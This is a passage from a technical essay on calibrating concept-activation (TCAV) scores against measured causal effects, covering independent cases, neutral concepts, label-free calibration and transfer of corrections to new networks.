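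Schnoor and colleagues' bird experiment fits this pattern. They compared the scores with two reference directions estimated from held-out photos. The pooled reference combined all the birds, while the balanced reference averaged the contrasts within each species, so it depended less on the mix of species. Scores with κ = 1 had the best Brier scores against the pooled reference, but the flatter scores with κ = 0.5 generally did better against the balanced one. Adding examples made some smoothed class scores slightly less accurate against the balanced reference. Neither reference is a measured effect, and the Brier scores left out photos whose reference sign was uncertain, so the experiment shows only that the best κ depends on the target.

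### How many independent cases are there?

The standard error of 0.05 for 100 cases assumes that the cases are independent. Cases that share a network or a CAV are not, because the network's quirks or the CAV's errors affect all of them. Suppose the 100 cases come from five networks, 20 from each, and outcomes within a network have a correlation of 0.3. The variance is then 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times as large, so the 100 cases provide about as much information as 15 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.12.

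LIBERTy offers few independent cases for calibration despite its size. Toker and colleagues have thousands of text pairs, but they made up to three changes to each original text, so many pairs share an original. With about seven concepts and three classes in each of the three datasets, the four models with open weights would give around 250 combinations of network, concept and class. Those combinations come from only ten distinct networks, because three of the models were fine-tuned once per dataset and Llama-3.1 was used without fine-tuning. The effects on the three classes also add up to zero, so the third follows from the other two. Ten networks might be enough to fit one or two parameters, but holding out three of them would give only a weak test.

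### Neutral cases and finite changes

A neutral concept has no effect, so it has no sign to predict. If the event is "the effect is positive", neutral cases count as failures, and a score of 1/2 should usually be corrected to something lower. That correction requires the second parameter in Platt scaling or a step function. Leaving neutral cases out would make the scores look better than they are, because an analyst testing a new concept doesn't know beforehand whether it is neutral. It is clearer to estimate separate probabilities that the effect is above 0.05, below −0.05 or in between. Each case's effect then has to be measured precisely enough to show which range it falls in.

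Wadekar and Soloff (2026), in *Calibration without labels in multiple testing*, show that one can calibrate the probability of neutrality without knowing the truth for any case. Their method relies on p-values for true null hypotheses being spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 concepts and estimates that 60% are neutral. About 6 of those 600 neutral concepts should then have p-values below 0.01. If 60 concepts in total do, about 10% of them are neutral. The method applies isotonic regression to estimates of this kind.

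For concept scores, this could help with sampling noise, but not with errors in the CAV's direction. The p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the sensitivity along the average CAV is zero. If that CAV is tilted away from the concept's true direction, a concept with no real effect can get a tiny p-value every time, and the method would count it as a discovery. Measured effects are still needed to catch such cases.

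The score and the effect also measure different things. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) relates TCAV to the gradient and the causal concept effect to leaving a feature out. As the earlier example of fully striped zebras showed, the two can disagree in sign even if the CAV is perfect. The correction lowers the probabilities to account for such disagreements, but it assumes they are as frequent as in the calibration cases. The change used to measure the effect should at least suit the photos. If the scores come from zebras that already have stripes, the relevant effect is that of removing the stripes, with its sign reversed.

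### Does a correction carry over to a new network?

Results from other fields are not encouraging. Kendiukhov compared scores for links between genes with experiments that turn down one gene and measure how the others respond. Isotonic regression reduced the calibration error to between 0.06 and 0.08. When Kendiukhov applied the corrections to another dataset, the error was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is too large for the probabilities to be of much use. Corrections fitted on that dataset had errors of at most 0.03. Part of the failure may come from a difference in how common real links were in the two datasets, and adjusting the log-odds could reduce that part.

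The same study is a reason to include simple baselines in the test. A gene's variance alone was a better predictor of which genes would respond than the scores for pairs of genes were. For concepts, a comparable baseline would be how often each concept has a positive effect in the other networks. A corrected score that can't beat this baseline provides no additional information about the network being tested.

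Gupta and De (2026), in *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis*, got a better result under easier conditions. They combined eleven statistical methods into one score for whether one variable drives another, and corrected it with isotonic regression on simulated data. The correction lowered the Brier score from 0.025 to 0.011 on new simulations that differed from the old ones only in their random numbers. Gupta and De say they have not established whether the correction transfers to new domains.

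Concept scores would probably involve the harder kind of transfer, because planted concepts tend to be easier than natural ones. A printed caption or a pasted dog looks much the same in every picture, so its CAV is cleaner and its effect is often larger. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) shows, for published research findings, that the chance of an estimate having the right sign depends on how widely the true effects vary. Under the earlier normal prior, a standardised sensitivity of 1.5 has a 0.92 probability of having the right sign if typical influences are three times the sampling noise, but 0.86 if they are equal to it. A correction learned from planted concepts would therefore tend to be overconfident about natural ones, even if the CAVs were equally good.

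An analyst could reduce the problem by measuring a few effects in the new network and re-estimating only the shift b. However, the concepts whose effects are easy to measure directly are the ones that someone can paste, print or edit, and the analyst hardly needs a score for those. The score would be most useful for concepts that nobody can edit convincingly, but these have no known effects to check the correction against.
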